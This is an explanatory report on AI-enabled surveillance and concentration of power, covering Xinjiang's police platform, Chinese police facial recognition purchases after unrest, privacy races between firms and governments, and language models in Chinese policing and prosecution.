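# AI-enabled surveillance, the concentration of power, and competition that erodes privacy

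## What AI changes about surveillance, and three claims about the danger

Surveillance is the systematic gathering and use of information about people in order to know or influence what they do. Governments, police forces, employers and other companies all practise it. AI-enabled surveillance uses machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, to collect, match, interpret or act on that information. Its best-known form is facial recognition, which matches a face in an image to a face in a database. A newer form uses large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read, summarise and search documents roughly as a clerk would, but faster and for less money.

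Critics make three claims about the danger. The concentration claim is that whoever controls AI surveillance systems gains power over everyone else. The race claim is that competition pushes governments and companies to adopt these systems and drop privacy protections. The hostile-hands claim is that the data can reach people who will use it to do harm. All three claims depend on a change in the cost of surveillance.

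### Collecting, linking, interpreting, acting

Surveillance has four steps. The first is collecting information, as when a camera records a street or a telephone company logs calls. The second is linking it, which means establishing that the man in the footage, the owner of the phone and the holder of a certain bank account are the same person. The third is interpreting it, by reading the messages or watching the footage and deciding what they mean. The fourth is acting on it, for example by keeping the man off a flight or sending officers to his home.

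Collecting surveillance data stopped being the hard part some time ago. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that when Edward Snowden leaked the secrets of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, a little over a decade earlier, its director wanted to "collect it all" and the agency gathered far more than it could analyse in real time. When it had to justify the programme to Congress, after spending billions of dollars, the only result it could show was the discovery of one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball, who worked on the Snowden reporting for the *Guardian*, sees the same problem in London, where cameras are everywhere but nobody watches the recordings, even when a bicycle is stolen and its owner wants them checked.

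Human attention was scarce in both places. Linking depended on it, and an analyst can compare only so many files. RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that AI methods can detect connections that human operators would miss in large, dissimilar datasets. Interpreting took even more attention, because somebody had to read or watch everything that might matter. Acting required officers who could turn up in person.

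That shortage protected people without the need for a law. Practical obscurity is the protection a person has when information about them exists but takes too much work to find and assemble. Ball gives an example of how weak this protection can be. Someone who once connected an anonymous TikTok account to a shop for a discount has left a record that ties the account to their real name, and perhaps to a home address. Only the effort needed to find that record kept the account anonymous.

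Legal rules tend to treat records one at a time, so they miss this. In Britain, the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) endorsed, with conditions, a lighter regime for intelligence agencies' bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The reasoning is sound enough for a single such dataset. It is weaker for twenty that software can join in an afternoon, because the expectation of privacy depended on the datasets being separate.

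*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the British campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, is the broadest recent attempt to assess how far intelligence agencies have adopted AI for surveillance. Agencies appear to use AI to gather and make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. The tools can probably analyse sentiment (the mood or attitude in a message), map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets. Mapping relationships is a form of linking, sentiment analysis is a form of interpreting, and identifying targets comes close to acting. The group thinks the change may be as large as the one in the 1990s, when the public began to use an unencrypted internet. It also reports that in 2025 the British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years, for technologies that may include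 AI.

Privacy International pieced together this account of likely use from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. Its full report of the same title says that it also relied on assumptions, drawn from other countries' practice and from what the tools can do. Sources closer to the agencies support a narrower account. Computer Weekly's *Investigatory powers* describes GCHQ and MI5, the British signals-intelligence and domestic security services, as using AI to gather data from several sources, find connections and pass the most significant results to human analysts. Horsley, New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence, had classified access to both of his country's agencies. His *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that they used AI for jobs such as triaging large or unstructured data for human analysis, and that neither agency had enabled AI decision-making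 or relied on AI outputs for decisions. He judged the two agencies cautious, so his finding may not apply to British or American agencies.

On this evidence, AI now does the linking and the first pass of interpreting, while people still decide what to do. But that first pass already changes who comes under scrutiny. An analyst who once had to choose a suspect before opening a file can now let software rank everybody and start from the top. Brian Leveson, the judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers in Britain, said AI could let investigations cover far more people than was possible before, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*.

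The new capability lies in what happens after data is collected, which the law mostly does not address. Horsley explains that under New Zealand's statute a warrant authorises the intrusion and not the use of AI as such, so the legal check applies to collection. Where legislators have written rules for AI itself, they have often exempted security agencies. Privacy International documents this for Britain, and *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) points to similar exemptions in Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act and in the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

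### Fewer people in control

Concentration of power is a shift of control over information and decisions to fewer people, who are harder to check or remove. The argument that AI causes this shift starts from a ruler's need for many people to watch a population and enforce orders. Those people can refuse, leak what they know, or fall behind on the work. Automation replaces some of them, so a smaller group can exercise more control.

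Tokson (2025), a law professor at the University of Utah, gives three arguments for this view in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*. First, a commander with a largely automated police force has fewer officers to win over, and in the extreme case one person controlling the system could dominate an area with no human supporters at all. Second, machines obey more reliably than people. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle and asked whether he was not ashamed, and he backed down. Such an appeal does not work on a machine, nor will a machine go to a newspaper afterwards. Third, cheap cameras and drones deter people as a huge police force would, without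 the payroll, and Tokson cites early evidence that protest falls where agencies acquire the technology. Constant surveillance may also give the authorities grounds to arrest almost anyone for a minor offense such as jaywalking, which lets them choose whom to arrest.

The reasons above make a good case that software can replace watchers, but the claim that it can replace enforcers is largely a forecast. Tokson describes semi-autonomous police robots as being at an early stage. His examples include Chinese police robots that recognise a wanted person and follow them until the police arrive, so for now a person still has to make the arrest and can refuse.

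A ruler could get round this without robots by monitoring the enforcers. Sampson, a former British surveillance-camera commissioner, writes in *Police use of AI ‘outrageous and unforgivable privacy invasion’* that London's Metropolitan Police covertly used AI to monitor its own officers' movements, communications and access to data. The software reportedly flagged almost 600 cases, 42 of them involving senior ranks, and 100 officers came under investigation for gross misconduct. Sampson finds the security case for such monitoring compelling, and the public has good reason to want corrupt officers found. But a ruler who feared leaks could use the same kind of monitoring to find officers who talk to journalists.

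Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, agree that AI sharply cuts the cost and labour of surveillance. They compared six systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and found that the same features enabled authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in varying combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between kinds of regime. The features were police use of administrative records, rules too weak to deter misuse, users who ignored the steps meant to keep a human in charge, and the encoding of protected traits such as ethnicity. Centralised systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight. Fragmented systems escaped it too, because responsibility was divided among suppliers, administrators and users. The study can't establish how common these problems are,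 since it covers only six systems, chosen partly because public documents about them exist. But it does suggest that control over people can grow without any one person or body holding all of it, a danger that the chain argument leaves out.

Sienicki and Sienicki raise a more basic caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), which examines what each route to disaster would require. They accept that surveillance, prediction and automated decision support may expand the influence of those who control them. But they argue that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either outcome has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Tokson provides part of that explanation by showing how automation could remove one means of correction, human refusal. His argument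 gives less reason to think that others, such as courts, elections and a free press, would all fail together. The claim that such control could become permanent goes further still.

### The race to collect

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party gains by lowering a protection, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all kept it. The table shows this for two companies, A and B, that each choose whether to protect their customers' privacy or collect all the data they can. Higher numbers mean a company does better, and only their order matters.

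| | B protects | B collects |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A collects** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A expects B to protect, A gets 3 by protecting and 4 by collecting, so A collects. If A expects B to collect, A gets 1 by protecting and 2 by collecting, so A still collects. B faces the same payoffs and also collects. Both end with 2, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to protect doesn't solve the problem, because each company still gains a point by breaking its promise, whatever the other does.

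A binding rule makes protecting the better choice for both A and B, whatever the other does, if the penalty is larger than the gain from collecting. With a fine of 1.5, collecting against a rival who protects yields 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from protecting. Against a rival who collects, it yields 0.5, which is less than the 1 from protecting. But the rule has to bind both. If only A faces the fine, A protects and gets 1 while B collects and gets 4, which is why a government may hesitate to regulate before its neighbours do.

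Customers who pay for privacy can have the same effect. If protecting privacy earns either company a premium worth more than 1, both protect it. If customers reward a company only for protecting privacy when its rival doesn't, the market splits, with one company selling privacy and the other collecting data. Customers must also be able to tell which company protects privacy, and that is hard to judge from outside.

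The table leaves out the people whose data is at stake, so a reader could mistake harm to customers for a race between companies. Two companies that both collect data may be in a race they would rather escape, or they may both be better off collecting, in which case there is no race between them and the losses fall on their customers. These situations look alike from outside, so evidence for the race claim has to show that the competitors would have preferred mutual restraint, or that one of them tried restraint and was worse off as a result.

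The claim is often stated in general terms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), which covers AI risk as a whole, counts race dynamics among the forces that make every other AI risk worse, because they press developers to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. It adds that coordination failures can block collective action even when everyone agrees on the problem. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* deals more closely with privacy and describes an apparent shift in regulatory attitudes under pressure from the AI race. If that is right, it weakens the most obvious remedy, because binding rules offer little protection when the governments that write them are themselves competing.

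### Data that outlasts its purpose

Data outlasts the intentions of whoever collected it. It falls into hostile hands when it reaches anyone able and willing to use it against the people it describes, such as a regime, an invader, a criminal or a stalker. This can happen through theft, sale or conquest, or when someone new takes over the office that holds the data.

A surveillance system can also stay in place while its use changes. This is function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes other than the one that justified it. Sampson thinks AI is especially prone to this because the buyer of a system soon discovers that it does other things equally well, and a public body has a duty to get full value for its money. The New Republic's *How ICE Keeps an Eye on Protestors*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*, describes how the American immigration enforcement agency ICE used drones,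 intercepted Signal chats, financial tracking and licence-plate readers against activists during unrest in Minneapolis. The operation relied in part on programmes from the early days of the PATRIOT Act, the counter-terrorism law of 2001. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls surveillance "infrastructure", meaning that the reason a government gives for buying the tools often does not limit what it later does with them.

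AI adds a risk that earlier warnings about databases could leave out, because an archive too large for anyone to read was fairly harmless. Once language models can read such an archive, a decision made years ago to collect the data has consequences that nobody considered at the time.

Public consent to one organisation using data for one purpose also doesn't extend to others who obtain a copy. In a poll of 3,554 British adults for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, reported by Computer Weekly, more people supported than opposed a national security agency processing personal data, even identifiable medical records. But respondents opposed the agencies sharing that data with political parties or companies.

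The hostile-hands claim is easy to make and hard to refute, because someone worse might one day control any database. A more specific version of the claim is that people in a register fared worse than they would have if the register had not existed or had held less information about them.

### Where the claims meet evidence

The most direct tests of the concentration claim are in China, where police in Xinjiang used a platform to select people for investigation and police forces bought facial recognition after protests, and in the United States, where federal agencies have linked government files and bought commercial data. An experiment in identifying anonymous internet users with language models is relevant to the fall in cost that all three claims assume. The cases relevant to the race claim are the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over domestic surveillance, AI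 companies' treatment of users' conversations, and the European Union's revision of its data protection rules. The population registers that enemies took over in Afghanistan and the Netherlands test the hostile-hands claim, as does the surveillance data that reached criminals in Mexico City. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to monitor everyone to prevent catastrophe also concerns concentration, but he argues that a world without such control might be more dangerous.

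## Xinjiang: a police platform that chose whom to investigate

Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In 2009 Uyghurs rioted in its capital, Urumqi, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese. From 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The government responded with a campaign against terrorism and, from late 2016, with mass detention. Human Rights Watch's May 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* cites credible estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps.

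The Integrated Joint Operations Platform was a police computer system that sent local officials the names of residents to investigate. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it. Outsiders know it mainly from four leaked bulletins, a leaked list of detainees and a copy of the app that officers used on their phones.

### From checkpoint to feedback form

The platform drew on data that residents could hardly avoid giving. Human Rights Watch learned from procurement documents that the platform's sources included cameras, some with facial recognition, and "wifi sniffers" that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Data also came from checkpoints and the entrances to schools and housing compounds. At some checkpoints, machines read the codes of people's phones without their knowledge as they walked through. Officials gathered the rest by hand.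 From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 cadres (employees of government agencies and state firms) to visit households regularly. The app prompted officials to record details such as people's height, blood type, religion, politics and the colour of their car.

The national identity number linked these records. From July 2016, for example, drivers in Xinjiang had to swipe their identity cards at petrol stations, where equipment also read their number plates. The platform could connect a driver, a car and a time without anybody comparing files. It also tracked the movements of phones, cards and vehicles, apparently for everyone in the region.

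Many alerts meant that two records disagreed, or that somebody had departed from what the authorities considered normal. Human Rights Watch found these examples in the app:

| What set off an alert | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|
| Somebody other than the registered owner bought petrol for a car | The reason, and whether it seemed suspicious |
| A household used an unusual amount of electricity | Whether it had bought new appliances, was renovating, farmed, or had no explanation |
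| An identity card went "off-grid" | Whether its holder had, for example, left to work elsewhere or gone into hospital |
| Somebody stayed abroad "too long" | Where they had gone, why, and whom they knew there |
| Somebody's relative opened a new phone account | Why the relative had done so |

The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention. One behaviour it treated as suspicious was "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door".

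An officer received the alert on a phone as an "investigative mission", with details such as the person's address and identity number. The officer then questioned the person or the family and filled in a form, which could cover bank accounts, relatives' phone numbers and any use of 51 "suspicious" network tools, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks that people use to get round censorship. Finally, the officer had to report whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

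When the platform flagged people at a checkpoint, police could be instructed to collect information, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. A former resident whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall entrance about a week after police released him from detention. The police told him they updated their list every day and that he should stay away from public places.

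Much of this account rests on the app's code. Human Rights Watch had no password and never connected to the police servers, so it saw the app's empty forms but no police data. It hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to examine the app. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP”* (2018) classifies four of its 24 findings as proven violations of human rights. These included the recording of blood type and political views, and the electricity data that officers received from headquarters. Cure53 assumed, but could not prove, that headquarters also used the app to direct investigations and arrests.

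### One week in June 2017

The leaked bulletins provide the missing evidence linking alerts to detentions. They belong to the China Cables, a set of secret Chinese government documents that ICIJ published in November 2019. The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

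In those seven days the platform sent local governments 24,412 names. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to "education and training", meaning the camps, and criminally detained another 706, together about two-thirds of the list. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and recorded that they could not detain 5,508 for the time being, which leaves some 400 names without an outcome.

Officials were not checking the names against evidence of crimes, and a person could be sent to a camp without having broken any law. The two-thirds figure therefore measures how readily officials detained people on a list, rather than how accurate the platform was.

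The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news" in a statement to the *Guardian*. It said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational training centres to prevent terrorism, and that trainees had full personal freedom. It also credited the government's measures with three years free of terrorist incidents.

ICIJ received the documents through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps work* (2019) reports that ICIJ compared them with state media reports and public notices from the time. ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* says that two people who had seen the signature of Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, recognised it on the documents. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched every official template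 he had seen. Mulvenon worked for a contractor to American government agencies, so his word alone is not enough to authenticate them, and a separate leak provides a better test.

### The people on the Aksu list

The second leak is a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees", the subject of Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020). It lists more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture, with each person's dates of detention and the reason for it, usually in a sentence or two.

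Officials detained one woman, Ms T, for "links to sensitive countries". A foreign number had called her four times in March 2017, and her entry gives the length of the calls in seconds. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered. Officials sent others to the camps for studying the Quran without permission or repeatedly switching off their phones. They cited terrorism or extremism for about one person in ten, without alleging that any of them had committed or plotted violence. For about four-fifths of that group, the only ground was that a relative had downloaded or shared "extremist" material or had been detained.

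The broadcaster Radio Free Asia obtained this list from a source in Xinjiang in late 2018, months before Human Rights Watch published the app's categories. Yet the reasons on the list closely match those categories and include the same foreign software. Uyghurs abroad also recognised 18 of the people named as immediate relatives. Human Rights Watch searched an official database of verdicts for 20 people whose crimes the list named and found none of them, though the database has large gaps. A forger would have had to guess the police app's internal categories and attach them to real families, so the list is very probably genuine. That makes the bulletins more credible too, since they describe the same system in operation.

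Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur. Uyghurs make up 80 per cent of the area's residents, so a list that ignored ethnicity would have included about 400 people from other groups. Most of the app's triggers, such as petrol and electricity, were neutral on ethnicity and religion. Unless somebody compiled the list from Uyghur detainees only, ethnicity must have affected who was selected at some point between the alert and the camp.

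### Fixed rules and a very large workforce

One of the platform's searches took ethnicity into account. Zapya is an app for passing files directly between phones, and its maker encouraged users to download the Quran and share religious teachings, according to ICIJ's *How China targets Uighurs one by one for using a mobile app*. In the Party Committee's *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the regional command reported that 1,869,310 Uyghurs in Xinjiang had used the app since July 2016. The command checked these users against groups it already distrusted, such as unauthorised imams, fugitives and people who had repeatedly shut down their phones. It counted 40,557 people with "harmful tags", about 2 per cent of the users.

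This search did not need machine learning, since any database can find the names that two lists share. The Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) relied on an even simpler rule, which picked out 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account on the same identity card at least three times.

Experts disagree about how sophisticated the platform was. Mulvenon described it to ICIJ as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgment with artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch thought that much of it worked by simple conditional statements ("if a, then b"), but added that nobody outside knew how the central system analysed its data. The leaked documents are more consistent with the simpler account, at least for 2017. So is one detail of the app. An officer could record that an identity card was missing because its holder was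 in political education, so the platform could apparently raise an alarm about people whom the state itself had locked up. Machine learning probably mattered most in the cameras that recognised faces and number plates.

The platform needed a great deal of labour. It created work for watchers and enforcers, whereas Tokson argues that automation lets a ruler manage with fewer of them. Local forces had to investigate the tagged Zapya users "one by one" and report back within three days. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to meet the platform's requirements that their eyes were red.

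Some officials stopped doing the checks properly. One official involved in running the system told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that nobody could finish all the checks if they took them seriously. When the platform lost track of a villager, officials would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. The official was unsure whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness. This is one person's account, and it describes the shirking as beginning only after a period in which the police took away anyone whom officials marked as suspicious. Still, a form of the human refusal that Tokson expects automation to remove survived here.

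The platform replaced few enforcers, but it made the existing ones easier to control. Its app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and logged their location whenever they submitted information. The authorities also detained officials they suspected of disloyalty.

### Who decided

With the platform, local officers no longer made the first choice of whom to investigate. The regional command set the criteria, the software applied them to everyone, and the officers received the resulting names.

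The officer could still clear the person, but the orders discouraged it. In Bulletin No. 14, the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee called people who were hard to check "risks within risks". In the Zapya case, the command ordered "concentrated training" for those whom officials could not yet clear of suspicion. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that superiors also ordered police to follow the platform without question, even though early versions wrongly marked some people as high-risk.

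Local officials' opinions still entered the platform as data. The command told officials to enter "unreliable" people into the platform so that it could watch for them. Some reasons on the Aksu list, such as "complex social ties" or having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, can hardly have come from a camera or a phone. In such cases, an officer may have received another official's suspicion in a form that looked like a machine's finding.

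Many of the detentions would probably have happened without the platform. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that every locality had arrest quotas, and that officials filled them with drunkards, people who quarrelled with neighbours and people who were lazy. The platform extended the authorities' reach. It could identify a woman because her sister had phoned from abroad, and it let a regional command apply one set of criteria to millions of people. This is concentration of power in the sense of the first claim. But China's constitution requires prosecutors or courts to approve arrests, and neither appears to have taken part in these detentions. The party had already bypassed that check without the platform, so Xinjiang offers little guidance on what such a system would do where courts still function.

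By 2018 and 2019, officials were also using the data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. In Turpan, they used it to select "politically reliable" Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. CETC also built a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, outside Xinjiang.

### Language models since 2023

Language models are an obvious fit for a system that lacks enough people to read reports and question residents. Ryan and colleagues traced their spread through the Chinese state between 2023 and 2025. Police bureaus have connected DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to their platforms. The bureau in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, announced in February 2025 that its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features to help deploy officers. Fujian's prison administration reported using DeepSeek to predict prisoners' behaviour by combining their communications,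 family background and risk assessments.

Much of this evidence consists of announcements, procurement notices and company marketing. It is better evidence of what agencies have bought than of what works, and police bureaus have an incentive to praise their purchases. Ryan and colleagues say the use of generative AI is at a relatively early stage in the networks that connect a city's sensors to its police command centres.

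Commercial AI models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for close monitoring, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. The state is therefore paying for models in minority languages, with the declared purpose of monitoring communications in text, audio and video, and is already testing some of them. If they work, they could do part of the reading that people have so far had to do in Xinjiang.

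Automation has gone further in censorship, where AI systems now scan huge volumes of online material and delete banned items within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such tools to smaller companies, which must by law censor their own sites. This legal duty has created a market that makes censorship cheaper. People still make the harder judgements. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still needed them for their cultural and political knowledge, though the researchers expect that need to shrink.

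The models are also censored. A Chinese standard from 2025 requires developers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable", and to test each model on at least 2,000 questions. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) reported research by Alex Colville of the China Media Project that seems to show the controls are tightening. People who get their answers from such a model may never learn that information has been left out. Ryan makes a broader version of this charge in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview that draws on the same research as his study.

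The closest successor to the Xinjiang platform, in the way it shifts decisions to software, is in Shanghai. Prosecutors there began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. The resulting system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or to grant probation when it recommends prison, has to explain why and submit a form for approval, but needs no such form to agree with the model. Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024, so a defendant's best chance of escaping conviction may be a prosecutor who is willing to drop the case against the model's recommendation. Defence lawyers receive no information about the algorithms or data behind an older Shanghai system that assesses how dangerous a suspect is.

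## Facial recognition bought by Chinese police after protests

The Xinjiang documents can't show whether surveillance technology makes a government more secure, because the authorities there were also detaining people on a huge scale. Elsewhere in China, the technology spread through ordinary police purchases, which left public records. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used these records to study whether facial recognition reduces unrest and whether the regime's demand for it speeds up innovation. They describe their results as the first direct evidence of AI's political consequences.

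The four economists used Chinese business records to identify 7,837 firms that make facial recognition technology. They then searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between these firms and public security agencies, mainly the police. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, the economists used GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

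### From unrest to purchase

The economists first checked whether police bought more facial recognition after unrest. They compared each prefecture (a unit between a province and a county, usually a city and its surroundings) with itself over time and controlled for nationwide changes in each quarter. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, police AI purchases in the next quarter were 0.20 standard deviations higher.

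A standard deviation measures how widely figures spread around their average. The average prefecture had 2.4 recorded events a quarter, and one standard deviation was about 18, so a rise of that size means an exceptionally turbulent quarter. Police responded by buying about 0.7 of a contract more. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back.

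The timing suggests that unrest led to the purchases, but something else could have caused both. A boom town, for example, might have more strikes and also a richer police force. To address this, the economists predicted unrest from the weather, which affects whether people demonstrate and which police can't control. They then checked whether purchases followed the predicted unrest. If so, a hidden local cause was less likely to be responsible. The effect estimated this way was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

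The weather method is less straightforward than it sounds. Beraja and colleagues used an algorithm to select the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted it poorly, so they combined local weather with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere. The algorithm also divides the data at random, and the published figures come from a single division. Across 100 such divisions, the median estimate was 0.241. This is much closer to the result of the simple comparison, so a figure a little above 0.2 is safer to use.

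### How much police AI dampened unrest

The effect of these purchases on unrest is harder to measure, because police buy more AI where unrest is common. A simple comparison of prefectures could therefore make AI look like a cause of unrest. The economists acknowledge that they cannot estimate the effect directly, so they tested if weather that encourages unrest had a weaker effect in prefectures whose police already owned more AI.

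The second equation predicts a prefecture's unrest from the weather, the stock of AI its police had bought by the previous quarter, and the product of the two. The product term measures how much AI changes the effect of the weather. In a prefecture with an average stock, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. One more standard deviation of police AI lowered this effect by 0.227, or about a quarter, to 0.691.

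The estimate is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. The data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half. When the economists also allowed for each prefecture's population, the estimate rose to 0.273 and became significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

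They ran the same equation with other variables in place of police AI. The table shows how much the weather's effect changes when each variable increases by one standard deviation.

| What the prefecture had more of | Change in the effect of favourable weather | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI | −0.227 | At the 10% level |
| Police AI and police cameras together | −0.569 | At the 5% level |
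| AI bought by agencies other than the police | −0.044 | No |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.011 | No |

AI bought by other agencies, such as hospitals and schools, had no measurable effect on unrest. This is the most useful of these results because it counts against an explanation unrelated to surveillance, that capable officials both buy AI of every kind and handle grievances well. If that explained the lower unrest, AI in hospitals would also have been associated with less unrest. High-resolution cameras bought without AI had no measurable effect either, which fits the idea that police had too few people to watch the footage.

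These checks can't cover everything police do after a protest. The economists controlled for police hiring, which barely changed the result, but they had no figures on how many informers police recruited or how many organisers they arrested. If the forces that bought the most AI also used these older methods more, some of the effect attributed to AI came from those methods.

In average weather, the equation gives almost no difference in unrest between prefectures with a lot of police AI and those with little (0.008 standard deviations), and a gap appears only when conditions favour unrest. "A quarter" therefore does not mean a quarter less protest. Prefectures with more AI and cameras combined had more unrest in average weather, probably because troubled places buy more equipment, and had less only when conditions clearly favoured unrest. So the evidence is that police AI reduced the peaks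 in unrest. Beraja put it more strongly in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, calling the technology "effective in chilling unrest". A regime may still care most about the peaks, since a large protest threatens it more than a steady series of small ones.

### Fewer recruits and more software

Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of new hires went to desk jobs instead of patrols. The software seems to have replaced some officers, as Tokson's argument about automated policing would predict, whereas the platform in Xinjiang created work for local officials. Officers at desks also don't have to face protesters. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021), from the United States Institute of Peace, argues that surveillance technology leaves protesters fewer chances to win over a regime's loyalists.

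The finding is a narrow one, though. It concerns new recruits and does not show that police forces shrank.

The second half of *AI-tocracy* examines firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the two years after winning the contract, such a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Roughly half of the extra products were for commercial customers. That split is approximate because the program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72 per cent of the time.

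Police contracts bring firms revenue and can also give them access to footage and identity records they could hardly collect themselves. Facial recognition improves with such data, and a firm can use what it has learned from one customer's data in products for another. But winning a contract in a city with unrest might also be a sign of good political connections. To allow for that, the economists compared these firms with others that had won contracts from hospitals, banks and similar bodies in places with as much unrest. The police contractors still produced more software, and the difference was clear in five of six versions of the test.

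Firms that won these police contracts were also about three times as likely to start exporting, though only 1 per cent of them exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The count of software products treats trivial and important programs alike, and Beraja and colleagues accept that most of the products were small advances. They found no sign that firms without contracts lost out, which suggests that the contracts added to innovation overall.

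Together, the two halves form a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases help firms improve it, and better AI helps to contain the next round of unrest. The economists call this an "AI-tocracy". AI supplies one part of the state's power to coerce, but they say that China's political stability does not rest primarily on AI, at least not yet, and that its AI industry does not owe its success primarily to repression.

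### Unrest that the news may have missed

A count of protests drawn from news reports is an imperfect measure of unrest in a country that censors its news. If facial recognition scared people out of filming protests and sending the pictures to journalists, recorded unrest would fall even if there were just as many protests as before.

The economists give three reasons to doubt that censorship explains their result. Earlier research found that Chinese censors generally left news of local unrest alone. The economists' totals were very similar to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. The results were also much the same for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. Heavy-handed censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but these checks leave open whether reporting of unrest fell fastest where police bought the most AI.

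Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, describe censorship and mass surveillance as growing together from late 2012 until 2020. Tightening that was uniform across the country would not distort the study's results, because the comparison removes anything common to all prefectures, but local tightening would. The study's category of "unrest" also covers more than protests, which made up only about a quarter of the events. The largest group was threats, including threats of a boycott.

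The data end in 2020, so they don't cover the protests of November 2022. After a deadly fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, people demonstrated against the government's strict Covid rules there, then in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Years of police purchases had not prevented the protests, even in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. This doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, which estimates in its main result that police AI leaves in place three-quarters of the effect of favourable conditions on protest. But the study measured how police AI affects scattered local protests, and the same tools may do less when a grievance shared by the whole country brings people out in many places at once. Within weeks the government had dropped most of the rules, though the protests were probably not its only reason.

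### Arrests in place of welfare

That retreat is the kind of concession that surveillance should make rarer, according to a theory in Xu (2020), *To Repress or to Co-opt?*. A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people has a reason to spend money on everybody. Pensions, clinics and help for farmers keep the moderates at home, and without moderates the radicals can't organise much of a protest. If the police can identify the radicals, locking them up is cheaper. Xu therefore predicted that as surveillance improves, arrests should rise and general welfare should suffer.

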